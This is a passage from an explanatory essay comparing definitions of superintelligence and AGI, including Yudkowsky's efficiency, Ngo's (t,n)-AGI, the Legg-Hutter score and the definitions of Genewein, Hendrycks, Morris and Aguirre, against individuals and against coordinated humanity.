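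They explained it differently, much as Grace's reading group disagreed about MegaEarth. If problems are getting harder, or each discovery has to wait for the one before it, an AI system that took over more computers would run into much the same limits as human scientists, but it might avoid those limits if human institutions are at fault. Yudkowsky mentions Max Planck's remark that new theories win when their opponents die, and speculates that an organisation has room for only a few "heroes", so other talented people stop trying. He also wonders whether universities know how to produce PhDs but not scientists. He thinks institutions are mostly to blame, though he concedes that the sociology of science is not really his field.

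### Kasparov against the World

Yudkowsky cites a 1999 chess game as an example of a group that used its members' thinking badly. Kasparov, then world champion, played over the internet against a "World Team" that anyone could join. Four young chess stars coordinated the team, a fifth master advised it, and its members chose each move by majority vote. More than 50,000 people took part in total, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves.

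Yudkowsky estimated that the voters had about 10¹⁸ connections between brain cells, against Kasparov's 10¹⁴. But the voters had to argue in words and could not copy skill from one person to another. A voter who had analysed a position carefully could not hand that understanding to a hundred others for each to explore a different continuation.

The game is weaker evidence than it appears from these numbers. Most of the voters were too weak to contribute much, so Kasparov was not facing the equivalent of 5,000 masters. Yudkowsky later added a note that Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's online forum, which let him follow his opponents' thinking while they could not follow his. Yudkowsky said this weakened the evidence substantially.

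The team also played far better than any of its members could have played alone, though not well enough to make up for Kasparov's greater skill. Kasparov said that he had never put so much effort into a game, and called it the greatest in the history of chess. Chess also suits a single player unusually well, since each move has to fit a plan for the whole game. Kasparov would have lost a contest to analyse a thousand separate positions in a week.

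### Actual and ideally coordinated humanity

Unlike the World Team, which had one aim, humanity has no single plan. Companies hide their results from competitors, governments fund rival programmes, and many people want opposite things. It therefore matters whether the "combined" capability in Bostrom's baseline is that of humanity as it is or of humanity ideally coordinated.

Whether an AI system outperforms humanity can depend on whether it is compared with what people are doing now or with what they could do if they reorganised. Suppose that 20,000 researchers are looking for new antibiotics, and an AI system can do the work of 100,000. It is then five times as productive as humanity's actual effort. But if governments moved a tenth of the world's 12 million researchers onto antibiotics, 1.2 million people would be working on them. Most would have the wrong training, but even at a quarter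 of a specialist's productivity they would do the work of 300,000 specialists, three times as much as the same AI system.

With more time, humanity could become even harder to surpass by training more researchers. The UN Statistics Division counts 4,358 researchers per million people in Europe and Northern America and 88 in sub-Saharan Africa. If every region reached the European and North American level, the world would have about 35 million researchers, nearly three times as many as in 2023. That would require decades of schooling and investment, so a fair comparison must also specify how long humanity has to prepare.

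Yudkowsky imagines something far beyond this. He argues that because John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century, had a brain of about ordinary size, humanity's raw brainpower must have at least the potential of seven billion von Neumanns who can read one another's minds. He uses this comparison to show how inefficient real civilisation is. His imagined civilisation would make a poor baseline, because no way of organising real people could turn them into telepathic geniuses. To mean anything definite, ideal coordination has to mean the best that real people could do with their real abilities.

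Actual humanity is the right standard for predicting what will happen, since a machine competes with the effort people really make. The right standard for claiming that a problem is beyond human ability is ideally coordinated humanity, since people might fail at something only because they never seriously tried. The distinction is especially important for planning, because the plans of rival companies and states often cancel out, while scientific work adds up to some extent even when nobody directs it. A machine with a modest plan and no internal opposition might therefore beat actual humanity at something a united humanity would find easy.

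### Are corporations already superintelligent?

If a group can exceed all its members, some existing groups may already count as superintelligent. The computer scientist Kuipers (2012) argued that corporations are artificial creatures that already take part in society as intelligent agents. Kuipers thought the risk of robots taking over was very small and that people should work out how to make corporations behave responsibly.

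*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and says that many organisations are more intelligent than humans. Economists already treat them as having preferences, and they are very good at getting what they want. They also try to become more intelligent by hiring analysts, buying computers and paying for AI research.

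The post quotes a reply from Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time. Muehlhauser reserved the term for something at least as good as people at nearly every skill, including composing music and proving theorems, and said that an organisation with such a range would be "kind of weird". He added that the brains in an organisation have to fit inside skulls, while an AI system could fill a warehouse. The post answers that many organisations also have warehouses of computers, and that only the skills relevant to an organisation's goals should count. The point about computers is fair, but counting only relevant skills would make a chess program as intelligent as anything could be, because it is built only to play chess.

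*Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia for which Yudkowsky wrote many of the AI entries, separates the tasks at which corporations excel from those at which they don't. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers, because thousands of people can work on the parts at once. If a company the size of Microsoft had wanted to win at Go in 2010, it could have done little better than let the best player among its employees play, and the world champion would still have won. According to the entry, corporate strategy resembles Go more than aircraft design, and companies often plan worse than their cleverest employees.

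Statistics shows why adding people helps so little with strategy. Suppose each person proposes one plan, and the quality of the plans follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The best of 100 plans will score about 125 on average, the best of a million about 149, and the best of eight billion about 164. Going from 100 people to eight billion adds only 39 points, and a plan that scored 250 would in practice never appear.

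Even this calculation overstates the group's ability in two ways. It assumes that people's ideas are independent, though people with similar training tend to have similar ideas. It also assumes that someone can recognise the best plan. In 2016 AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that expert commentators at first took for a mistake, and it won the game. A committee of Go players would probably have voted against the move. But the calculation also ignores the way real groups combine and improve their members' ideas.

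AISafety.info, an introductory website founded by the AI safety video maker Robert Miles, compares corporations with Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence. Corporations come closest to the collective form but don't reach it. They have no advantage in speed, since no number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute. They also lack quality, and the site suggests that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent Einstein's theory of general relativity. This can't be tested, and Einstein himself relied on mathematics that others had developed, so the example illustrates the claim but is weak evidence for it.

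A commenter on the LessWrong post said that organisations have severely diminishing returns as they grow. Someone replied, "Yet they rule the world anyway." A group doesn't have to be superintelligent to be powerful or to do harm.

### Efficiency, markets and science

Yudkowsky's main test for superintelligence is a property he calls efficiency. According to Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, a system is efficient relative to a person, within some field, if it never makes a real error that the person can systematically predict in advance. The definition has two parts:

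- Epistemic efficiency concerns beliefs. The person cannot predict in which direction the system's estimates will be wrong.
- Instrumental efficiency concerns plans. The system's plan always achieves its goals at least as well as the best plan the person can think of.

An efficient system can still be wrong, for example about how many hydrogen atoms a star contains. But if people could predict that its estimate would be 10 per cent too high, the system could use the same reasoning to correct it. A system that is efficient relative to all of humanity, in every field, is "almost surely superintelligent".

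Market prices are the standard example of epistemic efficiency. Share prices of large American companies are often wrong in hindsight, but Arbital argues that nobody can reliably predict changes of 10 per cent over a month from public information. Anyone who could predict such a change would buy or sell until the price moved and the opportunity disappeared.

Chess programs illustrate instrumental efficiency. When a strong program makes a move that looks foolish to an ordinary player, the player should conclude that the move is better than it looks. The program is efficient at chess relative to that player. When Arbital's page was written, programs were not quite efficient relative to the best human players, who could still sometimes find a better move.

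Corporations fail both parts of the test. Share prices often rise when companies dismiss their chief executives or abandon mistakes that investors had recognised for years. Investors who notice an error in a share price can profit by trading on it, which corrects the price, but they usually have no such way to correct an error in a company's strategy, so it can last. Hardly any companies even run internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product will be ready on time.

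A market can be epistemically efficient about some prices, but it doesn't make plans. Nobody knows how to pay a stock market to design a nuclear reactor and be confident that no engineer could suggest a better one. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker shows that whether a market as a whole accepts a trade can depend on its hidden internal state as well as on its prices. The other speaker replies that the argument was only ever that a sufficiently good optimiser will be efficient relative to people, and that something efficient relative to people need not be an optimiser.

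Efficiency differs slightly from superintelligence in the civilisation sense. A system could do far more science than all of humanity and still fall short of efficiency because it makes a few mistakes that people can predict. A system could also be efficient without surpassing anyone, if its plans were always exactly as good as the best human ones. One commenter on the Arbital page doubted that efficiency matters much for safety. The commenter argued that it is enough for many interesting effects but necessary for almost none, since a system can be dangerous or valuable when it is better than people at only some things. The commenter also thought an idealised corporation was a better model of future AI than an idealised human, but considered neither very good. Someone replied that efficiency is a simple way to distinguish important superintelligences from much weaker things such as corporations.

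The scientific community has a better claim than any company. It includes far more experts, and in research it clearly outperforms every individual. But it is slow, it wastes effort in all the ways Yudkowsky lists, and outsiders can often point to work it should have done. It also cannot exceed ideally coordinated humanity, because scientists are part of humanity, and a well-organised humanity would leave science to them. The same is true of every corporation and market. An existing group could still outdo the rest of humanity as it actually works. Kasparov beat the World Team, for example, but a united humanity could have asked him to choose its moves.

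## Two exact definitions, by Ngo and by Google DeepMind

Comparing a machine with a group of people requires specifying the group's size, how long it may work and what tools it may use. Bostrom's civilisation baseline fixes a date but leaves much of the rest open. In 2023 Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, specified the group's size and working time. In 2026 a team at Google DeepMind specified the tools as well.

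### Ngo's scale of working time

Ngo (2023), in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, treats AGI as a matter of degree. A system is a t-AGI if, on most cognitive tasks, it outperforms most experts who are given time t per task. Experts usually do better work with more time, so a system needs more ability to qualify at one day than at one minute.

| Time the experts have | Some tasks at which the system must beat them |
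|---|---|
| One second | Recognising objects in a picture, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
| One minute | Answering questions about a short text or video, looking up a fact |
| One hour | Sitting an exam, writing a short article, diagnosing a patient |
| One day | Negotiating a business deal, reviewing a scientific paper, developing a new app |
| One month | Founding a company, writing an operating system, making a scientific discovery |
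| One year | Almost everything |

In reply to a comment, Ngo explained that he was comparing what AI systems can do in any amount of time with what people can do in a limited time. A system could therefore spend a week on an essay and still meet the definition, as long as the essay is better than what most experts write in a day. He compared AI systems with experts because most people have hardly any experience of most tasks. Few people play serious chess, for instance, so beating most of humanity at it would show little.

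He gave several reasons for using time as the measure. People find it hard to stay on course over long periods, even though evolution presumably favoured those who could. The longer language models work, the further they drift from their training data, and training them on long tasks takes more computing power and calendar time. One commenter questioned the point about evolution, arguing that people have used abstract thought for only about 50,000 years, so natural selection has had little time to make them good at long, complicated plans. If so, such plans may be hard for people but not especially hard for machines.

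In 2023 Ngo judged that existing systems were 1-second AGIs, close to being 1-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from being 1-hour AGIs. He guessed very roughly that t would grow tenfold every 18 months, so that systems could work coherently over several days in six or seven years. Another commenter expected the growth to accelerate, because systems that could do every half-hour task or so would take over much of AI research.

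The scale stops at one year because Ngo thought a system that beat experts at year-long tasks would beat them at nearly everything. Some projects, such as proving Fermat's Last Theorem, take much longer, but he argued that people can almost always break them into parts that can be done without keeping the whole project in mind. A commenter objected that learning a profession takes more than a year. A system might do every existing job better than the experts and still be unable to learn a new profession for which there was no training data, so people would still have work to do.

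Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, pointed out in the comments that an expert's single second of thought may draw on years of preparation. The physicist Edward Witten could immediately answer many questions about string theory that were far beyond any AI system of 2023. Byrnes had helped to design a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. After a month or two of studying how the device behaved, he could immediately list the consequences of a design change that nobody had suggested before. Ngo replied that if the task includes the month of research, only a 1-month AGI would have to do it. He thought it unfair to test a machine on the questions one expert had been studying.

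This problem is larger when the comparison is with a whole civilisation. People who work together for one year bring everything they learned beforehand. The machine has read much of the same science, but it lacks what they learned from practice and never wrote down.

Byrnes also expected tasks of the same length to differ greatly in difficulty for AI. Summarising a 10,000-page book and doing original research on lidar might each take a person a month, but he thought language models would soon manage the summary and never manage the research. The second prediction looks doubtful now that systems built on language models have found new mathematical constructions and algorithms. Ngo agreed that AI would not master all 1-month tasks at once, but expected it to master them closer together in time than people would otherwise suppose.

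Another commenter asked how to classify a system that is a 1-second AGI at some tasks and a 1-day AGI at others. The word "most" settles this in principle, since the system only has to win at more than half of all cognitive tasks. But there is no agreed list of cognitive tasks to count.

### Beating eight billion people

Ngo added a second number to describe systems far beyond the best individuals. A (t,n)-AGI beats any group of n people who work together on a task for time t. He usually thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which could beat everyone alive working together on a task for a year.

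This notation can express both senses of superintelligence. A (1 year, 1)-AGI beats any single person who has a year for the task, which is close to the individual sense. Raising n to eight billion gives the civilisation sense. Intermediate values of n describe systems that could beat, for example, a laboratory but not an industry.

The word "any" is somewhat ambiguous when the group is small. Ngo also used it in a forecast that AI would beat any human at writing down effective plans by the end of 2025. He explained that he meant any one person's performance across a wide range of fields, rather than the best person's in each field. An AI system might write better business plans on average than any one consultant, yet lose to the leading specialist in every industry. With a group of eight billion people, the ambiguity disappears because the group includes all the specialists.

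Other difficulties get worse as the group grows. One commenter pointed out that eight billion people cannot in practice collaborate on a task for a year. Somebody has to grow food, look after children and keep the electricity on. The human side is therefore hypothetical, and its strength depends on whether we imagine people coordinating as they actually do or as they ideally would. Even with ideal coordination, a year is too short to turn a farmer into a microbiologist, so the machine would really be compared with today's specialists and an enormous supporting staff.

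The definition also works as intended only if larger groups are harder to beat. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* reports preliminary evidence that groups often outperform individuals of similar average intelligence. But if all eight billion people had to help write a poem, a machine might beat them and still lose to one good poet. It would then be a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI at poetry but not a (1 year, 1)-AGI, although the first is supposed to be harder to achieve.

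Some tasks gain little from extra people because their steps have to follow one another. Suppose that a project would take one expert 20 years. A tenth of the work consists of steps that must come in order, and the rest divides perfectly. With n experts, the project takes

20 × (0.1 + 0.9/n) years

Ten experts would finish the project in 3.8 years, a hundred in about 2.2, ten thousand in just over two, and eight billion in almost exactly two. A machine that could beat ten thousand people at this project could therefore also beat eight billion, or come very close. Neither group would finish within the year that Ngo allows, so the winner would be whoever had got further by then.

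The choice of tasks can therefore decide whether a machine qualifies. Thousands of extra people add little to an essay or a diagnosis. If most cognitive tasks are like these, and a (t,n)-AGI has to win at most tasks rather than all of them, a machine could qualify by outdoing the best individuals. It might still lose at the comparatively few enormous projects, such as building a space telescope, where civilisation is strongest.

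Ngo also left open how much computing power the machine may use, including how many copies of it may run and for how long. He thought a principled measure would be the fraction of the world's computing power that a task requires. In most cases, though, he expected the hard part to be doing the task at all, and a system that could do it would almost always need a negligible fraction. When a commenter proposed recording the machine's electrical power in watts and its running time in hours, he said he was more interested in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it performs, because people cannot turn most of the world's power into computation. He added that it might eventually matter whether a machine does many operations per second for a short time or fewer for a long time.

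His expectation is more convincing for one expert than for eight billion. A system that does one expert's work with a millionth of the world's computing power uses only a small share of it. But if matching eight billion people on a task that divides well requires eight billion copies, they will need 8,000 times as much computing power as the world has. A much cleverer system would need fewer copies. Without a limit on computing power, however, the definition describes what a machine could do in principle, which may be far more than it could do with the computing power available.

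### The Legg-Hutter score

The Google DeepMind team started from a mathematical theory of intelligence that two of its members, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, had published almost twenty years earlier. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

In this theory, an agent is anything that receives information and chooses actions. An environment responds to each action with new information and a reward. In one example, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up. If the guess is right, the agent keeps the coins. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent eventually notices and changes its guess.

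The Legg-Hutter score adds up an agent's results in every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its score.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all computable environments whose rewards add up to no more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
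- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

A string of a trillion zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program can print it by repeating one instruction. A long random string has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string can print it.

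The weights fall quickly as complexity rises. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Raising an agent's expected reward from 0.5 to 0.6 in the simpler environment therefore adds about a hundred times as much to its score as raising it from 0 to 1 in the more complex one.

Legg and Hutter could not weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They gave more weight to simpler ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. People who see the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 next, although a more complicated formula also fits all four numbers and gives 58. Under this weighting, agents that expect the simpler pattern score higher on average.

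Narrow systems score badly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, would achieve very little in most other environments, so Legg and Hutter conclude that it would score lower than a very basic learning program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well in the past. That program would play chess very badly, but it could exploit simple patterns almost anywhere.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, has the highest possible score. It begins by treating every computable environment as a possible description of the world, with simpler ones more probable. After each observation it updates the probabilities, then takes the action with the highest expected reward across all possible futures. A specialised agent may beat AIXI in a particular environment, but no agent can beat it on the weighted average. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in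 general, so nobody can build AIXI or calculate an agent's exact score. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to turn the definition into a practical test. They noted that the measure is "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a calculation can approach the true value but nobody can be sure it has reached it.

The score also depends on an arbitrary choice of reference machine, because a program's length varies with the machine that runs it, just as it varies with the programming language. Legg and Hutter recognised that a different reference machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple.

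*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how large the effect can be. Leike and Hutter constructed a case in which, under AIXI's prior, any departure from a certain policy will probably end all future reward. AIXI then follows that policy, however poor, unless the expected reward from doing so is almost zero. The choice of reference machine can bring AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum, or any computable policy's score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They concluded that the score is "entirely subjective". Their examples are contrived, but they saw no accepted way to choose a natural reference machine that would rule them out.

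Critics have also questioned the preference for simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and performance in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity of more than 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on its performance in the remaining few. Twelve characters of ordinary text take up about 100 bits, and any realistic description of the search for an antibiotic would be far longer. The score therefore gives almost no weight to the kind of work at which civilisation most clearly outperforms individuals.

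It also doesn't count the time an agent spends choosing an action, since the environment waits. Much of humanity's advantage over one person comes from doing more work in the same time, and this raises the score only if it leads to better choices. Even a single person's score is unknown. Legg and Hutter noted that much of the human brain specialises in processing information from the senses, and wondered whether people would score very highly compared with some learning programs.

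### The experts of 2010

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, use the score loosely, as a reason to think of intelligence as a continuum, with AIXI at the far end and artificial superintelligence (ASI) somewhere between AGI and AIXI. They therefore see no need for an exact threshold. They acknowledge the criticism that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for AI systems that act in this one. In response, they suggest one could restrict the tasks to those of present and future human interest, or give such tasks more weight.

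Genewein and colleagues' working definition does not use the formula. It says that an ASI exceeds the performance of large groups of human experts "on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity". AlphaGo does not qualify, because it only plays Go. An ASI may consist of millions of copies working in parallel. They chose large groups as the standard to avoid deciding exactly where an individual ends and a collective begins.

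They also say that an ASI should, at a minimum, reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and knowledge of 2010. A group of this size is comparable to a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. In a footnote, Genewein and colleagues explain that the machine has to beat the best that such a group could achieve, whether through its best individual or through a team of the ideal size. If the task were to write a poem, for example, the group could leave it to its best poet, and beating a worse poem written by a committee would not be enough.

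If the group has 30,000 members, it puts in 300,000 expert-years of work over ten years. A machine could outperform it by producing a better result or by producing an equally good one sooner. A machine ten times as fast as the whole group would do that work in one year. People would need 300,000 experts to do as much in a year, and the work would have to divide perfectly among them.

A tenfold speed-up isn't possible for every task. Genewein and colleagues list several limits that would apply even to an ASI, and one is that the physical world runs in real time. Suppose the task is to find out whether a drug is still safe after patients have taken it for ten years. If no simulation is accurate enough to replace the patients, the machine also needs ten years, and it can do better only by choosing a better drug or designing a better trial.

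The minimum is very demanding for a single problem but small compared with everything humanity does. The world's 12 million full-time researchers do 300,000 years of work about every nine days, spread over a vast number of problems. Divided into 400 groups of 30,000, they could complete 400 ten-year projects in a decade. A machine that worked ten times as fast as one group, on one project at a time, could complete ten. It would outperform the experts on every project it attempted but do only a fortieth as much research as humanity.

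### Why the experts have no later technology

The date of 2010 fixes the level of human ability that a machine has to exceed. Without a date, that level would keep rising as people acquire better tools and textbooks. In the extreme case, a group with any difficult task could first build an ASI and then have it do the task. Everything the machine could do would then count as something people can do, and no machine could ever be superintelligent. Genewein and colleagues say that this is clearly against the spirit of their terms. They add that the group in their definition would not have the resources to build an ASI first.

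This is probably right, although nobody can check it. In the real decade from 2010 to 2020, AI researchers got as far as GPT-3, a language model that wrote fluently but often reasoned badly, and they had the help of a worldwide industry that kept making better chips. An ideally coordinated group might have recognised the best methods sooner, but its 30,000 people would have had to improve the chips as well as the software.

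Bostrom's fixed baselines also prevent later inventions from raising the standard. But the experts know nothing discovered after the baseline date, so the standard becomes easier to meet the later someone builds the machine. For example, biologists showed how to use CRISPR, a precise method of editing genes, in 2012. If the task is to correct an inherited disease, the experts of 2010 must first invent CRISPR or something equally good, while the machine can read about it. The machine would then owe part of its victory to other people's work. A machine built in 2040 could draw on thirty years of discoveries that the experts lack.

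Another possible test would count a machine as superintelligent once adding people to its work, however many, no longer improved the result. This test needs neither the date nor the imaginary experts. It resembles Yudkowsky's idea of efficiency, since in both cases people have nothing left to correct or contribute.

But a machine can be far better than people and still gain a little from their help. For example, the best chess players could sometimes improve on the moves of programs that were far better than them. Those programs would not have counted as superhuman at chess under this test.

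The test can also be too easy to pass. A machine might work so quickly, or explain itself so badly, that adding people would not improve its results, even on tasks where a large group working alone would outperform it. The test also leaves the original puzzle in place, because the people who joined in could build a second, better machine and contribute that. Comparing the machine's result directly with the experts' result, as Genewein and colleagues do, shows which side is more capable, and the date keeps the experts from using a machine to win.

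### Which definition is harder to meet

| | Ngo: (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI | Genewein and colleagues: minimum for an ASI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Everyone alive | Tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts |
| Working time | One year | Ten years |
| Total human effort | 8 billion person-years | 300,000 expert-years, for a group of 30,000 |
| Tools | Not specified | Technology and knowledge of 2010 |
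| Tasks | Most cognitive tasks | Virtually all tasks and domains of human activity |

On most tasks that divide well, a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI has to meet a harder standard than a system compared with 30,000 experts working for ten years, because it competes against about 27,000 times as much human effort. This figure exaggerates the difference, because most people are not experts in anything relevant, but the world's researchers alone would do 40 times as much work in one year as the 30,000 experts would in ten.

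The eight billion people presumably also have the tools of their own time, including AI systems. This makes them stronger and brings back the puzzle that the date of 2010 was meant to solve. When Ngo proposed his definition in 2023, it was reasonable to assume that humanity could not build a superintelligence within a year. If that ever becomes possible, no machine could meet his definition unless the definition also excluded help from AI.

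The longer deadline favours the smaller group when each step of a project has to wait for the one before. Suppose breeding a new variety of wheat takes eight growing seasons, one a year, because breeders choose the parents of each generation from the results of the last. Thirty thousand experts could complete all eight seasons within their ten years, while eight billion people with one year could complete only one, however many fields they planted. A machine might therefore get more out of a single season than all of humanity could, but be worse than the experts at learning from eight in a row.

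If Ngo is right that people can almost always break long projects into shorter parts, such cases are rare. A machine that could beat all of humanity at each year's part should also beat 30,000 experts over ten years, if it could carry what it learned from one year to the next. But winning at "most" tasks is a weaker requirement than winning at "virtually all" of them. A machine that beat all of humanity at 70 per cent of cognitive tasks and lost badly at the rest could meet Ngo's definition but not the other.

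Nobody can run either contest. Genewein and colleagues say that designing a finite, practical benchmark for general superhuman intelligence is an unsolved problem, partly because people can no longer supply better answers to compare with the machine's. They suggest having AI systems create new tests automatically, or setting open-ended goals such as scientific progress. Such progress comes irregularly, so a test based on it would give slow and unreliable feedback.

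Long-unsolved research problems could provide a partial test. In some fields, researchers have already spent hundreds of thousands of expert-years on a problem without solving it. A machine that solved such a problem would have outperformed them. However, they may have been badly organised, and the definition requires the machine to beat well-organised people. The machine would also have to do the same in virtually every other field.

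## How superintelligence differs from AGI

The gap between AGI and superintelligence depends on how AGI is defined. Some researchers set the threshold at the level of one educated adult, which leaves an enormous gap before a machine could outdo civilisation. Others require an AGI to match the best person in every field, which makes the gap much smaller.

### Where AGI begins

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares an AI system with one well-educated adult. It divides intelligence into ten abilities, following a theory that psychologists use to design intelligence tests, and gives each a tenth of the total score. The abilities include mathematics, reading and writing, reasoning about new problems, and storing new information in long-term memory. A system that matches the adult in all ten abilities gets 100 per cent and counts as AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored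 27 per cent and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent, with both scoring zero for long-term memory storage.

The score has a ceiling, so it can't show how far a system surpasses the adult it is compared with. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics, and a machine that surpassed every living mathematician would receive the same. A machine that made great scientific discoveries could still fall short of AGI if it stored no new memories, because it would score at most 90 per cent. The score has these limits because Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and they explicitly exclude the combined knowledge and skills of all educated people.

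Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with a series of levels in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023). In their scheme, a general system's level depends on how well it performs at most cognitive tasks.

| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
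| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| Expert | At least as good as 90 per cent of skilled adults |
| Exceptional | At least as good as 99 per cent of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than every human |

Morris and colleagues think the Competent level comes closest to what most earlier writers meant by AGI. In OpenAI's charter, AGI means systems that act largely on their own and do better than people at "most economically valuable work", a higher standard that Morris and colleagues match to the Exceptional level.

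Even the Competent level is harder to reach than it sounds, because the word "skilled" limits the comparison to people who have the relevant skill. A system's English writing, for example, is compared with that of people who are fluent in English. Nobody has more than a small fraction of the world's specialised skills, and someone who speaks no Finnish will translate a Finnish contract worse than any Finnish speaker. If each of these skills counts as a separate task, no human reaches the Competent level.

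A general system at the Superhuman level is an artificial superintelligence, which can do a wide range of tasks "at a level that no human can match". This is close to the individual sense of superintelligence, though the Superhuman level doesn't require a large lead. Genewein and colleagues call their definition similar to this level, even though theirs requires a machine to beat large groups of experts. Shane Legg worked on both papers, so one researcher's publications can differ on this point.

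The most demanding definition of AGI comes from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) reserves "full" AGI for a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. Aguirre points out that no human has this kind of intelligence, but that large collections of top experts would have it if someone could combine them. He suggests imagining the ten most capable people one knows of, including scientists, engineers and political leaders, combined into one person who never tires and speaks a hundred languages.

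Aguirre's table of terms has two grades below full AGI, one for systems that compete with average people and one for those that compete with experts. He puts superintelligence above full AGI, as a system that outperforms "collective human expertise". Its advantage may be in generality, quality, speed or some other measure, so a system that did the same work as the world's experts, only much faster, might qualify.

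He also makes autonomy part of his definition of AGI, alongside breadth and competence. Morris and colleagues treat autonomy separately, so a system that could do any job but acted only when asked could still reach a high level on their scale.

### One machine, several verdicts

The definitions differ greatly in how they classify a machine that is slightly better than the best living person at every cognitive task, works independently and thinks at ordinary human speed.

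| Definition | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | AGI, with a score of 100 per cent |
| Aguirre | Full AGI |
| Morris and colleagues | Superintelligence |
| Bostrom's 2014 definition | Not superintelligence, because its lead is too small |
| Genewein and colleagues | Not superintelligence if tens of thousands of experts could outperform it |

Aguirre's AGI is therefore nearly the same thing as Morris and colleagues' superintelligence. Two people who agree on everything a machine can do could still disagree about whether to call it AGI or superintelligence.

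Researchers also disagree about how to classify ChatGPT. Morris and colleagues classed the 2023 version as Emerging AGI. They also report that Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, two prominent AI researchers, considered that year's best language models to be AGI already because they could handle so many topics and tasks. Yet in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) write that most experts still regard ChatGPT as narrow AI, which they define as a system that performs a single function. That label fits badly, since the same program writes essays, translates and writes software.

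*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) used five measures of AGI to assess the claim that current systems qualify because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim succeeded only when AGI was measured by task performance. It failed when AGI was measured by levels of capability, by psychological tests or by how efficiently a system learns new skills. The fifth measure, which was economic, was inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing workers.

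Aguilera Briones concludes that these measures capture different things, rather than giving rival estimates of one quantity. A single author chose the definitions and did all the scoring, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts on particular systems carry little weight. The general point doesn't depend on those verdicts. As long as people are measuring different things, better evidence about what a machine can do won't settle whether it is AGI.

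### Four differences

The most important difference is that an AGI has to match individual people, while a superintelligence in the civilisation sense has to outdo people working together. Percentiles understate this gap. A system that outperformed 99 per cent of the researchers in every field would still be worse than the remaining 1 per cent at their own work. That is about 120,000 of the world's 12 million researchers, and humanity could give each problem to one of them. A system that outperformed each of those 120,000 as well would reach the top of Morris and colleagues' scale, but it would still have to compete with all of them working together.

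AGI and superintelligence both have to cover most of what people do, so breadth distinguishes them from narrow AI better than it distinguishes them from each other. A superintelligence might also do things that people can't do at all. Morris and colleagues give decoding thoughts from brain signals and communicating with animals as possible examples. A test that contains only human tasks would miss such abilities.

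Definitions also differ on how large the machine's lead has to be. For AGI, a draw is usually enough. Bostrom requires a superintelligence to exceed people "greatly", without putting a number on it. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) does use a number. At the top of its scale, a system has to surpass teams of experts in every family of tasks on which both sides compete. For each family, the margin is

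m = (system's average score − experts' average score) / standard error of the difference

and a typical requirement is that m be at least 2. The standard error measures how much the difference might be due to chance, and it shrinks as the number of tasks grows.

Suppose the system averages 81 points and the experts 80, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of 5 across tasks. Over 100 tasks, the standard error is 5/√100 = 0.5, so m is 2 and the system passes. Over 25 tasks, the standard error is 1, so m is 1 and the same lead isn't enough. The margin measures how confident one can be that the system is ahead, so a system that is barely ahead can pass if there are enough tasks. The scale has other requirements, including continuing self-improvement, but meeting them doesn't make a one-point lead any larger. A lead that small might disappear if the experts hired more colleagues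 or organised themselves better.

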